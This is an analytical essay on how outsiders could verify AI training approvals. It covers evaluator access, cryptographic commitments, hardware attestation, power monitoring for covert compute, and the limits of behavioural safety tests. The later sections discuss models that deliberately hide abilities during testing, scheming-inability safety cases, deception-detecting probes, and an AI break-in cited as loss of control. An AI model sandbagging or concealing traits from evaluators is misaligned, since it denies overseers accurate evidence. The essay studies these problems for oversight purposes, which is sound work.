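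A narrow assignment has some advantages. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. METR and Redwood Research had already faced this problem when they investigated OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days on site and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human's. Apollo's six specialists may learn more about subversion than a team with a broader assignment would.

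But checking a sign-off takes far less work than studying a model. One examiner could probably find out in a few days whether a run had the written safety case that OpenAI's September guidelines call for, when somebody last edited it, and whether any executive who could veto the run had objected. None of OpenAI's first four assessments includes this task.

METR could observe approvals at Anthropic on the public's behalf. Most of its earlier reviews covered models already in use, but an evaluator working in the building might see an approval while there is still time to question it. However, Anthropic has promised access to systems and people, which does not necessarily include being present when executives approve a training run. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR's promise to describe the scope, access and limits of its work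 openly, so readers should eventually learn how much of the approval process it could observe.

### Who chooses the examiner, and who pays?

Financial auditors have a conflict of interest because the companies they audit pay them. METR largely avoids this because it is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies or from the employees of frontier developers. It is still well funded. METR's *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million over six months in 2026. The companies do give METR large amounts of free use of their models, which it needs for its tests.

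Anthropic has similar rules for choosing evaluators. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must be independent of the developer, so they can't, for example, own its shares or take its funding.

METR depends most on access to companies' unreleased models. It can lose that access if it offends a company, and no donor can replace it. METR's admissions in the Frontier Risk Report suggest that this dependence has already affected what it publishes, at least in small ways.

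The simplest remedy is to let someone else choose the examiner. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could do this, since it can request an external review of the company's risk reports. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026). A reviewer appointed by the trust would have less reason to worry about annoying the company's managers.

Brundage and colleagues would also standardise the terms of engagement, so that a company couldn't choose whichever auditor asked for the least. They would make auditors disclose their financial relationships and require a waiting period before people moved between an auditor and an AI company, in either direction. The waiting period could make audits hard to staff, because the field has so few experts and many of them have worked for the companies they would be examining.

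Companies reasonably worry that examiners might leak confidential information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Even so, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. If every frontier company let in several groups of examiners, attackers would have many more targets.

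### A standards body run by the companies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says it would turn the companies' public safety commitments into practical benchmarks and help developers test models before release. The companies were still considering whether the body should assess models itself. They had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to be its chief executive.

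OpenAI and Anthropic both promised "employee-level" access and then offered very different things, and OpenAI has separate terms with each of its four assessors. A shared definition of access would let outsiders see whether a company had kept its promise. Shared standards could also specify what an examiner should look for in a training approval, such as a dated safety case and a record of who objected.

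The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) compares the plan with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. FINRA examines its members and can fine or expel them, but the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it and must approve most of its rules. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the AI companies were going ahead without government oversight. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they had originally wanted federal involvement.

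Most of the money would come from the industry, and Cohere, a smaller AI developer, has compared the plan to a cartel. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejects coordination on safety standards altogether and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products. The new body could therefore have no power over a company that stayed out, and perhaps little over a founder that broke its rules. The body that Brundage and colleagues propose for auditing the auditors would be stronger, because the government would have final approval over its standards.

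### Employees as witnesses

An examiner usually reads the record after a decision has been made, but employees were there at the time and may know things the record omits. At Tarn, the testers knew about the second score, and two committee members knew that the chief executive had dropped their objections from the approval. In its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic whether anyone had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it. In October 2026, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private.

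Around the start of that month, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its own investigation. In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally, without giving details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

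OpenAI said the three researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. The researchers called the explanation a pretext.

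Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has not published what the three did, and it may have legal or privacy reasons for that. The researchers' accounts are consistent, but all three have an interest in the outcome. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. This seems likely even if OpenAI's account is true, because an employee who has read both sides still doesn't know which conversation with an examiner might get them fired.

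It would help if the company listed in writing what staff must not tell an examiner, such as the details of a model's architecture, and promised not to punish them for sharing anything else. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close, since it names the excluded subjects and encourages staff to talk about the rest. At OpenAI, Apollo will speak to people whom the company has selected and who will know what happened to Korbak.

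Employees can also go to the authorities. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit, unlike any evaluator's contract, can force a company to hand over documents and make its staff testify under oath.

California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report that they reasonably believe their company has broken that law or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the company has done.

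SB 53 protects disclosures only to listed recipients, and outside evaluators are not on the list. One of Tarn's testers could safely tell the attorney general that the committee never saw the 31% score. If the tester told an embedded evaluator instead, any protection would have to come from the evaluator's contract with Tarn.

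## Can a company prove what it approved and trained without revealing it?

Outside examiners can't be sure whether a company has edited an approval since signing it, and they may not be able to publish everything they read. Cryptography could help with both problems. It is much harder to prove that the chips ran the training the company approved.

### Fixing the approval in advance

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code like those that witnesses check at the internet's root key ceremony. If someone changes one comma in the file, the code changes completely. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the file, or to find two files with the same code. Tarn could use a hash function like this:

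1. On 27 February Tarn finishes the approval file, and a computer adds a long random number to it.
2. Tarn hashes the file and the number together. A standard function such as SHA-256 produces a code of 64 characters.
3. Tarn publishes the code the same day and keeps the file and the number secret. The chips start on 2 March.
4. In September an auditor asks for the approval. Tarn hands over the file and the number, and the auditor hashes them again.

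If the two codes match, the auditor is reading exactly what Tarn had written by 27 February. If someone has since changed the limit from 20% to 40%, the codes will differ. This method is called a cryptographic commitment, and it takes almost no computation.

The random number prevents a rival from guessing the file's contents. Suppose Tarn fills in a standard form whose wording everyone knows. The decision is "approve" or "refuse", each of the five committee members signs or doesn't, the limit is a whole percentage from 1 to 100, and the date falls within the past year. There are then 2 × 32 × 100 × 365, or about 2.3 million, possible files. A rival could hash them all on a laptop in seconds, find the one that matches the published code and read the whole approval. If Tarn adds a random number 77 digits long, the rival has to guess that too, which is infeasible.

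Tarn could still cheat by committing to both answers. On 27 February it hashes one file that says "approve" and another that says "refuse", and leaves each code with a different lawyer. If Heron goes well, Tarn reveals the approval. If Heron causes a disaster, Tarn reveals the refusal and blames an engineer for starting the chips without permission. Each file matches its code, so an auditor who saw only one would find nothing wrong.

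A public log can stop this if it allows only one entry per run. Tarn would have to enter Heron's code before the chips started, and anyone could spot a second entry. The log must also be append-only, meaning its operator can add entries but can't secretly change or delete them. Each time the log grows, the operator publishes a new code computed from all the entries so far. If an old entry disappears, the new code no longer fits the earlier ones, and anyone who kept an earlier code can prove it. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose fraudulent website certificates.

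The log needs some rules. Tarn might enter Heron twice under different names, so each entry should state which data centre the run will use and when. Outsiders have to compare the codes they receive, or a dishonest operator could show one log to the regulator and another to journalists. A law or contract must also require Tarn to open every entry to an auditor eventually, or Tarn could claim to have lost an embarrassing file. If the log also included refusals, the auditor could count the runs that Tarn had turned down.

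Rivals can learn from an entry that a training run is coming. A regulator could instead keep the entries private and publish one code a day covering all companies' entries, but the public would then depend on the regulator to notice duplicates.

### Showing one line and hiding the rest

With a simple commitment, Tarn has to reveal the whole file or nothing, but a hash tree lets it reveal a single field. Suppose the approval has eight fields: the decision, the signatory, the date, the votes, the limit, the test score, the dataset and the length of the run.

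Tarn adds a separate random number to each field and hashes the two together, which gives eight codes, C1 to C8. It then hashes the codes in pairs, so C1 and C2 give C12, C3 and C4 give C34, and so on. Hashing those four codes in pairs gives C1234 and C5678, and hashing these two gives a single code called the root. Tarn publishes only the root.

Later a journalist asks who signed. Tarn reveals the signatory's name, the random number for that field, and the codes C1, C34 and C5678. The journalist hashes the name and its number to get C2, combines C1 with C2 to get C12, combines that with C34, and combines the result with C5678. If this produces the published root, the name was in the approval when the root was published. The journalist learns nothing about the votes or the test score. Even in a tree with a million fields, revealing one takes only about 20 extra codes.

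A company can prove that a record hasn't changed even if its contents are false or misleading. Tarn's approval said "reviewed by the safety committee" but left out two objections. A matching hash would show only that nobody had altered that misleading sentence. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes a system for checking the fine-tuning of private models, treats tampering with data and dishonest computation as separate problems. Matching hashes show that nobody has tampered with the stored data, but somebody has to repeat part of the computation to find out whether the company did it honestly.

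Having a neutral party write the record can make it more reliable. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a platform that trains a model on the user's behalf and signs a record of the dataset, the settings, the software and the finished model. On a computer with a consumer graphics card, making the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. But users can't run their own code on the platform, because they could use it to falsify the record. A frontier company would find this restriction hard to accept, because its engineers write new training code all the time. The platform also doesn't check the quality or purpose of the data, so it would sign an accurate record of a dangerous dataset.

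### Did the run match the approval?

Heron's approval covered 90 days of training on a dataset without the pathogen research. An outsider could check this in several ways, each of which requires trusting something different.

| Technique | What it can prove | What outsiders learn | What they must trust | Ready for a frontier training run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running samples of the training | The declared data and settings produced the model | Whether the run passed, if the checking happens on a sealed computer | The chips' logging software and the sealed computer | No: a determined cheat might forge the records |
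| Secure enclaves | A particular program ran on particular inputs | Codes for the program and inputs, and the result | The chip's maker and its physical defences | No: closer for testing a finished model |
| Receipts from chips | Totals, such as the size of a run | The total, or just whether it was under a limit | The chip's sealed case, its design and the factory | No: still a design in 2025 |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A fixed model gets a certain score | The score and the model's general design | The mathematics and the software | No: far too slow for whole training runs |

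The first approach is the most fully worked out. In 2023 Shavit proposed a scheme in which the chips keep a few traces of their work and the company has to account for them. Applied to Heron, it would go roughly like this:

1. Each chip's firmware, its built-in control software, interrupts training at random moments, perhaps once every ten days. It copies the share of the model's weights that the chip is holding into Tarn's storage, hashes the copy and saves the hash where only the firmware can write.
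2. Tarn keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and regular saved copies of the whole model. It gives the inspector hashes of the transcript.
3. The inspector picks chips at random, confirms their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the saved hashes.
4. For each hash, Tarn has to say which transcript explains it.
5. Tarn loads that transcript onto a small cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster starts from one saved copy of the model, repeats the training up to the next and compares the results.
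6. Programs on the same cluster check the transcript against the approval. They can count the operations and search the data for pathogen research. The inspector learns whether Heron passed without seeing the data or the weights.

The interruptions have to be random because Tarn could otherwise load a harmless set of weights just before each one. The scheme works because even a share of the weights contains millions or billions of numbers, which depend almost entirely on the data, the settings and their order. If Tarn handed over a transcript that left out the pathogen research, re-running the affected parts should produce weights that differ from the snapshots. Snapshots from after day 90 would show that the chips were still training Heron.

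The results never match exactly, because tiny differences in how the hardware does arithmetic build up. The inspector therefore has to accept a result that is close enough, so a company could cheat slightly without being caught. Companies could make their training exactly repeatable, but *OVIG* (2026) warns that this can raise costs or change the training itself. The paper proposes a cheaper check based on the updates a model receives during training.

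Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would need to examine. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and the rules limit training runs to 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, a bit under half the size of Heron. To have a 90% chance of catching a run at least double that limit within a month of its end, inspectors would have to sample about 60 chips a year. Smaller runs leave fewer traces, so catching them takes more samples. Catching runs of around 10²⁵ operations anywhere in a world with ten million chips would take roughly 232,000 samples a year. Shavit estimated that this would require about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

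The method's weak point is that Tarn might be able to forge the transcript. Researchers have found ways to forge the records used in earlier versions, and Tarn would have an advantage over most forgers because it knows its model's real history. It might even be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original run. Shavit left the search for a provably secure method to future work. In the meantime, an inspector could keep some tests secret, so that Tarn would have to commit to a transcript without knowing how the inspector would examine it.

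Tarn could also commit to its data and settings by having the firmware log a hash of both before training began, when Tarn couldn't yet know what the later weights would be. This would make forgery much harder and tie the run directly to the approval of 27 February. But it doesn't obviously work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own training data during the run. Outsiders have recently had the most questions about reinforcement learning runs, such as those OpenAI paused and restarted in 2026.

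### How many checks are enough?

Re-running all of Heron would cost as much as Heron did, so an inspector would check a random sample of short segments. If a fraction *f* of the segments break the rules, each check has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on an innocent one. The chance that *k* checks catch at least one bad segment is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 1% of segments break the rules, 299 checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one. A longer run doesn't need more checks if the same share of its segments break the rules.

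Suppose the inspector divides Heron's approved 90 days into 100,000 segments, each about 78 seconds of work for Tarn's 100,000 chips. Repeating 299 of them would take 0.3% of the original computation, or about 27 days on a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips working equally efficiently. Storage might be a bigger problem. Shavit expects that each saved copy of a large model may take terabytes, so 100,000 copies could fill well over a hundred petabytes.

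The 95% figure depends on several assumptions:

- **Tarn has listed every segment.** Sampling can't find a segment that is missing from the list, such as one from the extra 40 days.
- **Tarn can't predict the choice.** The inspector has to choose at random, and only after Tarn has committed to its records.
- **Every check works.** If re-running a bad segment reveals the problem only half the time, the inspector needs 598 checks.
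- **The violation is big enough.** If only one segment in 10,000 breaks the rules, the number of checks rises to almost 30,000.

The last assumption could easily fail at Tarn, because a few hundred papers on pathogens would be a tiny part of an enormous dataset. It would be better to find them with a program that searches all the data in the transcript. The random checks would then only need to confirm that Tarn trained on the data it handed over, which is easier.

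*SciCheck* (2026) shows how to combine hash trees, public records and random checks. After each pass through the data, the system puts the saved copies of the model into a hash tree and records the root on a public ledger. It then picks segments to check using a number that didn't exist when the root was recorded, such as the hash of the ledger's next block. The person training the model keeps the chosen segments and deletes the rest, which avoids most of the storage problem. A frontier company could do something similar every day.

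### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a part of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner cannot see inside it. When a program starts there, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a private key that never leaves the hardware. This process, called hardware attestation, lets an outsider check the signature and learn which program ran.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the idea to safety tests. The company supplies its model, the auditor supplies the test, and the enclave runs the test without showing either side the other's secrets. A signed result would have tied Tarn's score of 12% to the exact version of the model that produced it, so an auditor who knew which version customers use would have seen that the score came from that one. Tarn could still have run both tests and shown the committee only the lower score. To prevent that, the enclave would have to log every test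 at the start.

The slowdown seems tolerable for this kind of work. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that it was usually below 7% on a single Nvidia H100 chip running language models. That result is weak evidence of how much training across 100,000 chips would slow down.

Attestation of training has so far worked on a smaller scale. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, described a prototype that uses a security chip found in most servers. The chip checks the machine's software at startup, then issues a certificate linking the training code and data to the finished weights. The prototype covered only fine-tuning, and no third party had audited it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* gets around the limited capacity of enclaves by using them only to repeat selected parts of the work.

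For a frontier training run, the enclave would have to cover many thousands of chips. In April 2025, the secure mode on AI chips did not yet cover work shared between several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), attesting to AI workloads still needed more research before regulators could rely on it.

Outsiders must also trust the chip's maker and the seal around the enclave. Shavit notes that security experts generally expect that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation. A company that owns its data centre has that access. Physical inspections would help, because most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide.

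### Chips that issue receipts

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, smaller processor that would monitor everything going in and out of the chip and sign receipts for its work. The processors would combine their receipts into a broader claim, for example that a model took fewer than 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders would learn that the model was under the limit, but not by how much. Trying to open the case would erase the key used to sign the receipts.

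The same hardware could enforce an approval as well as check it. Chips could block any large run that lacked a valid licence. If Heron's licence had lasted 90 days, the chips would have stopped on day 90, even if the team had wanted to continue. Whoever issued the licences would have great power, so the proposal allows for rules that require several parties to agree, including rival states.

People would have to trust the factory as well as the design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that representatives of rival blocs watch production and that testers examine a random sample of finished devices in detail. By the same sampling formula, testers who examine one device in every 1,000 have a 63% chance of catching at least one if someone slips 1,000 compromised devices into production. States that couldn't agree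 on a design might put two processors in each device, one from each side, and have it lock if their outputs differed.

The proposal's overhead has not been measured. Aarne and Petrie mention overheads of 5% and 10%, but only as an illustration. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues expected early versions to compromise on security and to support only fairly simple rules.

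### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Unlike an enclave, it doesn't require trusting a chip. A company could in principle prove that a certain dataset and certain settings produced a certain model, while keeping all three secret.

Proving how a model was trained without revealing the training is slow, because the company has to turn every calculation into mathematical constraints and prove that they hold. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition network. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, and a frontier model is vastly larger than that network. Lightweight fine-tuning, which changes only a small set of added weights, is more practical to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025)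 reports that proving each step took about 17 to 31 seconds and that a laptop could check the final proof in about a fifth of a second.

Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by proving something about the finished model instead of its training. The auditor first chooses what to measure and which scores would be acceptable. The company then commits to its weights before the auditor picks the test questions, so it can't adjust the model to suit them. Then the company proves the committed model's score.

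Proving a model's main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor could check the result in less than half a second. These times are for short texts and don't cover a complete safety evaluation, but they are short enough that proving a test score could become routine long before proving a training run does.

The auditor has to know the model's architecture, which Anthropic doesn't share even with METR. A proof of this kind also can't show how Tarn trained the model. It might show that the finished Heron scores below 20% on a biology test, but Heron could get that score whether Tarn trained it for 90 days or 130. If Tarn committed to the version that refuses dangerous questions, the score would be misleading even though the proof was valid.

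### What about computing that nobody declares?

All these methods start with a training run that the company discloses. The company could secretly do another run on chips the inspector already knows about, or in a building the inspector has never heard of.

Power draw is a useful clue to what known chips are computing, because the company can't compute without electricity and an inspector can measure it without relying on the company's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the power draw of an Nvidia H200 and distinguished training from running a finished model and from other kinds of computing with 97% accuracy, even for models their detector had not seen before.

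*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that compares a chip's current with a recording made during permitted work and sets off an alarm when the two differ. In the main test, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. However, if the original recording is corrupt, the monitor can miss hidden training and give no sign that anything is wrong. The test also used only one chip and a very small model.

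An inspector may prefer one power meter for a whole building to a probe on every chip. In large training runs, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that a meter could detect at least 96% of undisguised runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Against the best disguise they tested, the meter still caught at least 87% of runs over a full day. In small experiments, that disguise also at least roughly doubled the computation needed to train a model. These results are encouraging, but the power data was simulated.

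Working out how much computing took place from electricity use is much harder, because the energy used per operation varies with the kind of arithmetic and the numbers involved. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power meter alone couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do in its declared type of arithmetic. Assuming the inspector could also re-run the declared work and had other restrictions in place, the figure fell to 5.9%.

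At Tarn's scale, 100,000 H100 chips running at full speed for 90 days could perform about 7.7 × 10²⁶ operations. If the same 5.9% applied to them, Tarn could hide about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, more than four times the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk. Power meters would therefore work best alongside other checks, with inspectors using the readings to decide where to look.

Hidden buildings are a separate problem, though satellite images can reveal the largest ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much electricity as a small city, and that unusually high consumption could prompt an inspection. Heron's 100,000 chips would need about 120 megawatts, so Tarn could hardly hide them in one place. A satellite image would show the site but not what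 the chips were doing.

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The paper cites work by the research group Epoch AI, which used public sources to locate sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a government could find more. It had more success tracing chips to their owners, and linked 15.7 million of them to specific companies.

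A company or state might split one training run between several small sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each. Each centre would use about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and hundreds of ordinary data centres already use more. Training this way would cost more, but a government determined to break an agreement could probably afford it.

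Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of hunting for data centres. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so an inspector could count them as they leave the factory and ask each owner to account for them. This works less well for chips bought before the tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

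### Could anyone verify that training followed a safety case?

In a safety case, a developer might claim that it filtered the data, tested the model at certain points and kept a monitor running throughout. These claims are harder to verify than the claim that a run lasted 90 days. Scher and Thiergart considered how one country could verify that another was following a safety case, and they combined most of the methods above. Inspectors would re-run parts of the training, and either repeat the tests or have an enclave sign the results. A tamper-proof log would record the experiments that the case relied on. The weights would stay in a few secure sites, where inspectors could confirm that the promised monitoring was in place. Someone would also have to make sure that nobody was training a different model without a safety case.

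They thought this would probably work if somebody developed the technology, but judged the mechanisms "generally not technologically mature". A government that needed the answer soon would need much more access, such as having inspectors read the developer's code. Verification could show only that the developer had followed the safety case, so the case would still have to be good.

In 2025 other researchers reached similar conclusions about rules for AI computing in general. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states couldn't yet verify such rules but could after about five years of serious effort. Verification would require purpose-built hardware in data centres, and at least one data centre that all sides had inspected and trusted to run the checks. Baker and colleagues expected that a determined state could get around checks based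 on chips and sensors until the technology improved substantially. They considered whistleblower programmes and staff interviews much closer to ready, though it was unclear how well these would work against people determined to lie.

These forecasts assume that the cheat may be a government with excellent hackers. A regulator dealing with a company like Tarn has an easier job, because it can demand documents, question employees under oath and prosecute anyone who lies. It could already require companies to log a commitment to each approval, since that needs no new hardware. Shavit suggests that companies also publish hashes of their training transcripts for large runs. If Tarn had done both, an inspector could have gone to the data centre in April with the approved dataset's hash and compared it with the hash of the files the chips were reading.

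## If a sign-off is verified, does that show the model is safe?

Heron could still turn out to be dangerous even if Tarn had done everything properly and outsiders could verify it. In that case, the committee would have applied the published limit of 20%, seen every test result and recorded the objections. A witness would have watched the vote, and the chips would have trained on the approved data for 90 days and then stopped.

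People who rely on a sign-off usually want to know whether the company followed its procedure, whether its evidence was sound and whether the model is safe. Every method of observing an approval directly helps check the procedure, and some also help check the evidence. None can show by itself that the model is safe, because safety depends on what the model will do in situations nobody has tested.

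| Method | What it shows about the procedure | What it shows about the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public announcement | What the company says it did | Little, unless it includes detailed results |
| Witness | What happened in the room | Nothing, unless the witness also reads the file |
| Cryptographic commitment | The record existed by a certain date | The company chose its test before it knew the score |
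| Signed result from a secure enclave | A named test ran on a named model | The score is genuine, but the test may be a poor one |
| Re-running parts of the training | The run matched the approval | The company described its data truthfully |
| Outside examiner | Who decided, and under which rules | Whether the results support the conclusion |

Even the procedure is hard to check if the company never says what would count as failing. OpenAI, for example, did not say what result would have kept its largest training run on hold in August 2026.

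### A signed safety case that missed a fire

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft with no automatic fire suppression.

RAF Nimrod XV230 had a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up with a Ministry of Defence team, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the hazard that destroyed the plane was in both groups, according to an extract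 from the inquiry's findings in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

A witness could truthfully have confirmed that the sign-off happened and that an independent adviser took part. Someone who read the hazard list could have found the unresolved hazards, including the fatal one. But even if engineers had resolved every hazard on it, the list might have left out another fault.

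### Which safety claims can tests support?

An engineer could have inspected the Nimrod's pipe directly, but most evidence about AI models is behavioural, meaning that testers give a model tasks and record what it does. Seth and Sankarapu (May 2026) argued in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that such tests cannot support some of the most important safety claims.

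Seth and Sankarapu say that laws and policies written since 2019 increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not begin to escape control and lacks catastrophic capabilities. But tests record only a model's outputs. A model that hides a trait during testing produces the same record as one that never had it, so the record cannot establish that the trait is absent. They call a safety claim "fragile", though not necessarily false, if independent people cannot reproduce the check or if the evidence does not support the conclusion.

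They accept that tests are good enough for some purposes, such as measuring bias or showing that a model has a certain ability. Tarn's score of 31% is therefore stronger evidence about the model's abilities than a genuine 12% would have been, because a model that completes 31% of the dangerous tasks can do those tasks. A low score could mean that the model lacks the skill, that the testers didn't try hard enough, or that the model held back.

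*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. In this theory, what a tester can establish depends on which differences the tester can perceive. If a model perceives all of those differences and more, and knows how the tester perceives things, it can ignore the extra differences and answer as a weaker model would. No behavioural test can expose an exact imitation. A safety case that relies only on such tests to show that a model lacks an ability must therefore assume that the model cooperated.

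An outside review of a real safety case found the same gap between a test result and a conclusion about safety. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the stealth and awareness of its situation that it would need to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining that argument. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did not reliably show these skills on the test tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in real use.

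They also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, though nobody had been hiding anything. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case when it decided to deploy the model, so even a perfect safety case might have had no effect on the sign-off.

Seth and Sankarapu are less convincing about the law. They rate California's SB 53 among the instruments whose assumptions go furthest beyond what outsiders can verify. But SB 53 only requires companies to describe their assessments honestly, not to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. They also wrongly state that SB 53 has no civil penalties. They do acknowledge that many governments may have deliberately asked for an accountable process because certainty is unattainable. That seems the better reading of SB 53, though the public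 could still mistake compliance for proof of safety.

They want laws to state what behavioural tests can establish, and to set different standards of proof for limited, testable claims and for claims that something is absent. They also want evaluators to examine models' internal activity, for example with a linear probe, a simple program that uses this activity to predict things such as whether a model is being deceptive. In one study they cite, probes detected 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

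In their proposed pilot, a company would supply three kinds of evidence for a specific claim:

- a probe that detects when the relevant behaviour should occur;
- an experiment that alters parts of the model to find out which ones produce the behaviour;
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training.

An independent verifier would repeat the work in a secure enclave, using minimum pass marks set in advance, and publish the outcome even if the company failed. Seth and Sankarapu think the probes and smaller versions of the experiment are feasible now on models with up to 70 billion weights, but that the full set is not yet feasible on the largest models.

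The pilot is worth trying, but it would not settle the hardest cases. Its example claim is that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, which is much easier to define and test than the absence of hidden objectives. Mahran also shows that probes have the same kind of limit as testers: if a probe gives the same reading for two internal states, that reading cannot rule out either one. And because a probe needs a model to examine, it could inform a decision to resume reinforcement learning, but not the decision to start Heron.

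### How much is a passed test worth?

A test can be useful without being conclusive. Suppose Tarn thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is over its limit. Tarn's test catches 80% of models over the limit and never flags one below it. If the model passes, that chance falls to about 8%.

If half of the models over the limit would hide their ability perfectly, the test would catch only 40% of them, and a pass would lower the chance that a model is over the limit from 30% to about 20%. The test would be worthless, leaving the chance at 30%, only if every model over the limit would hide its ability perfectly. The value of the test therefore depends on how many of these models would succeed in hiding their ability, which researchers can investigate.

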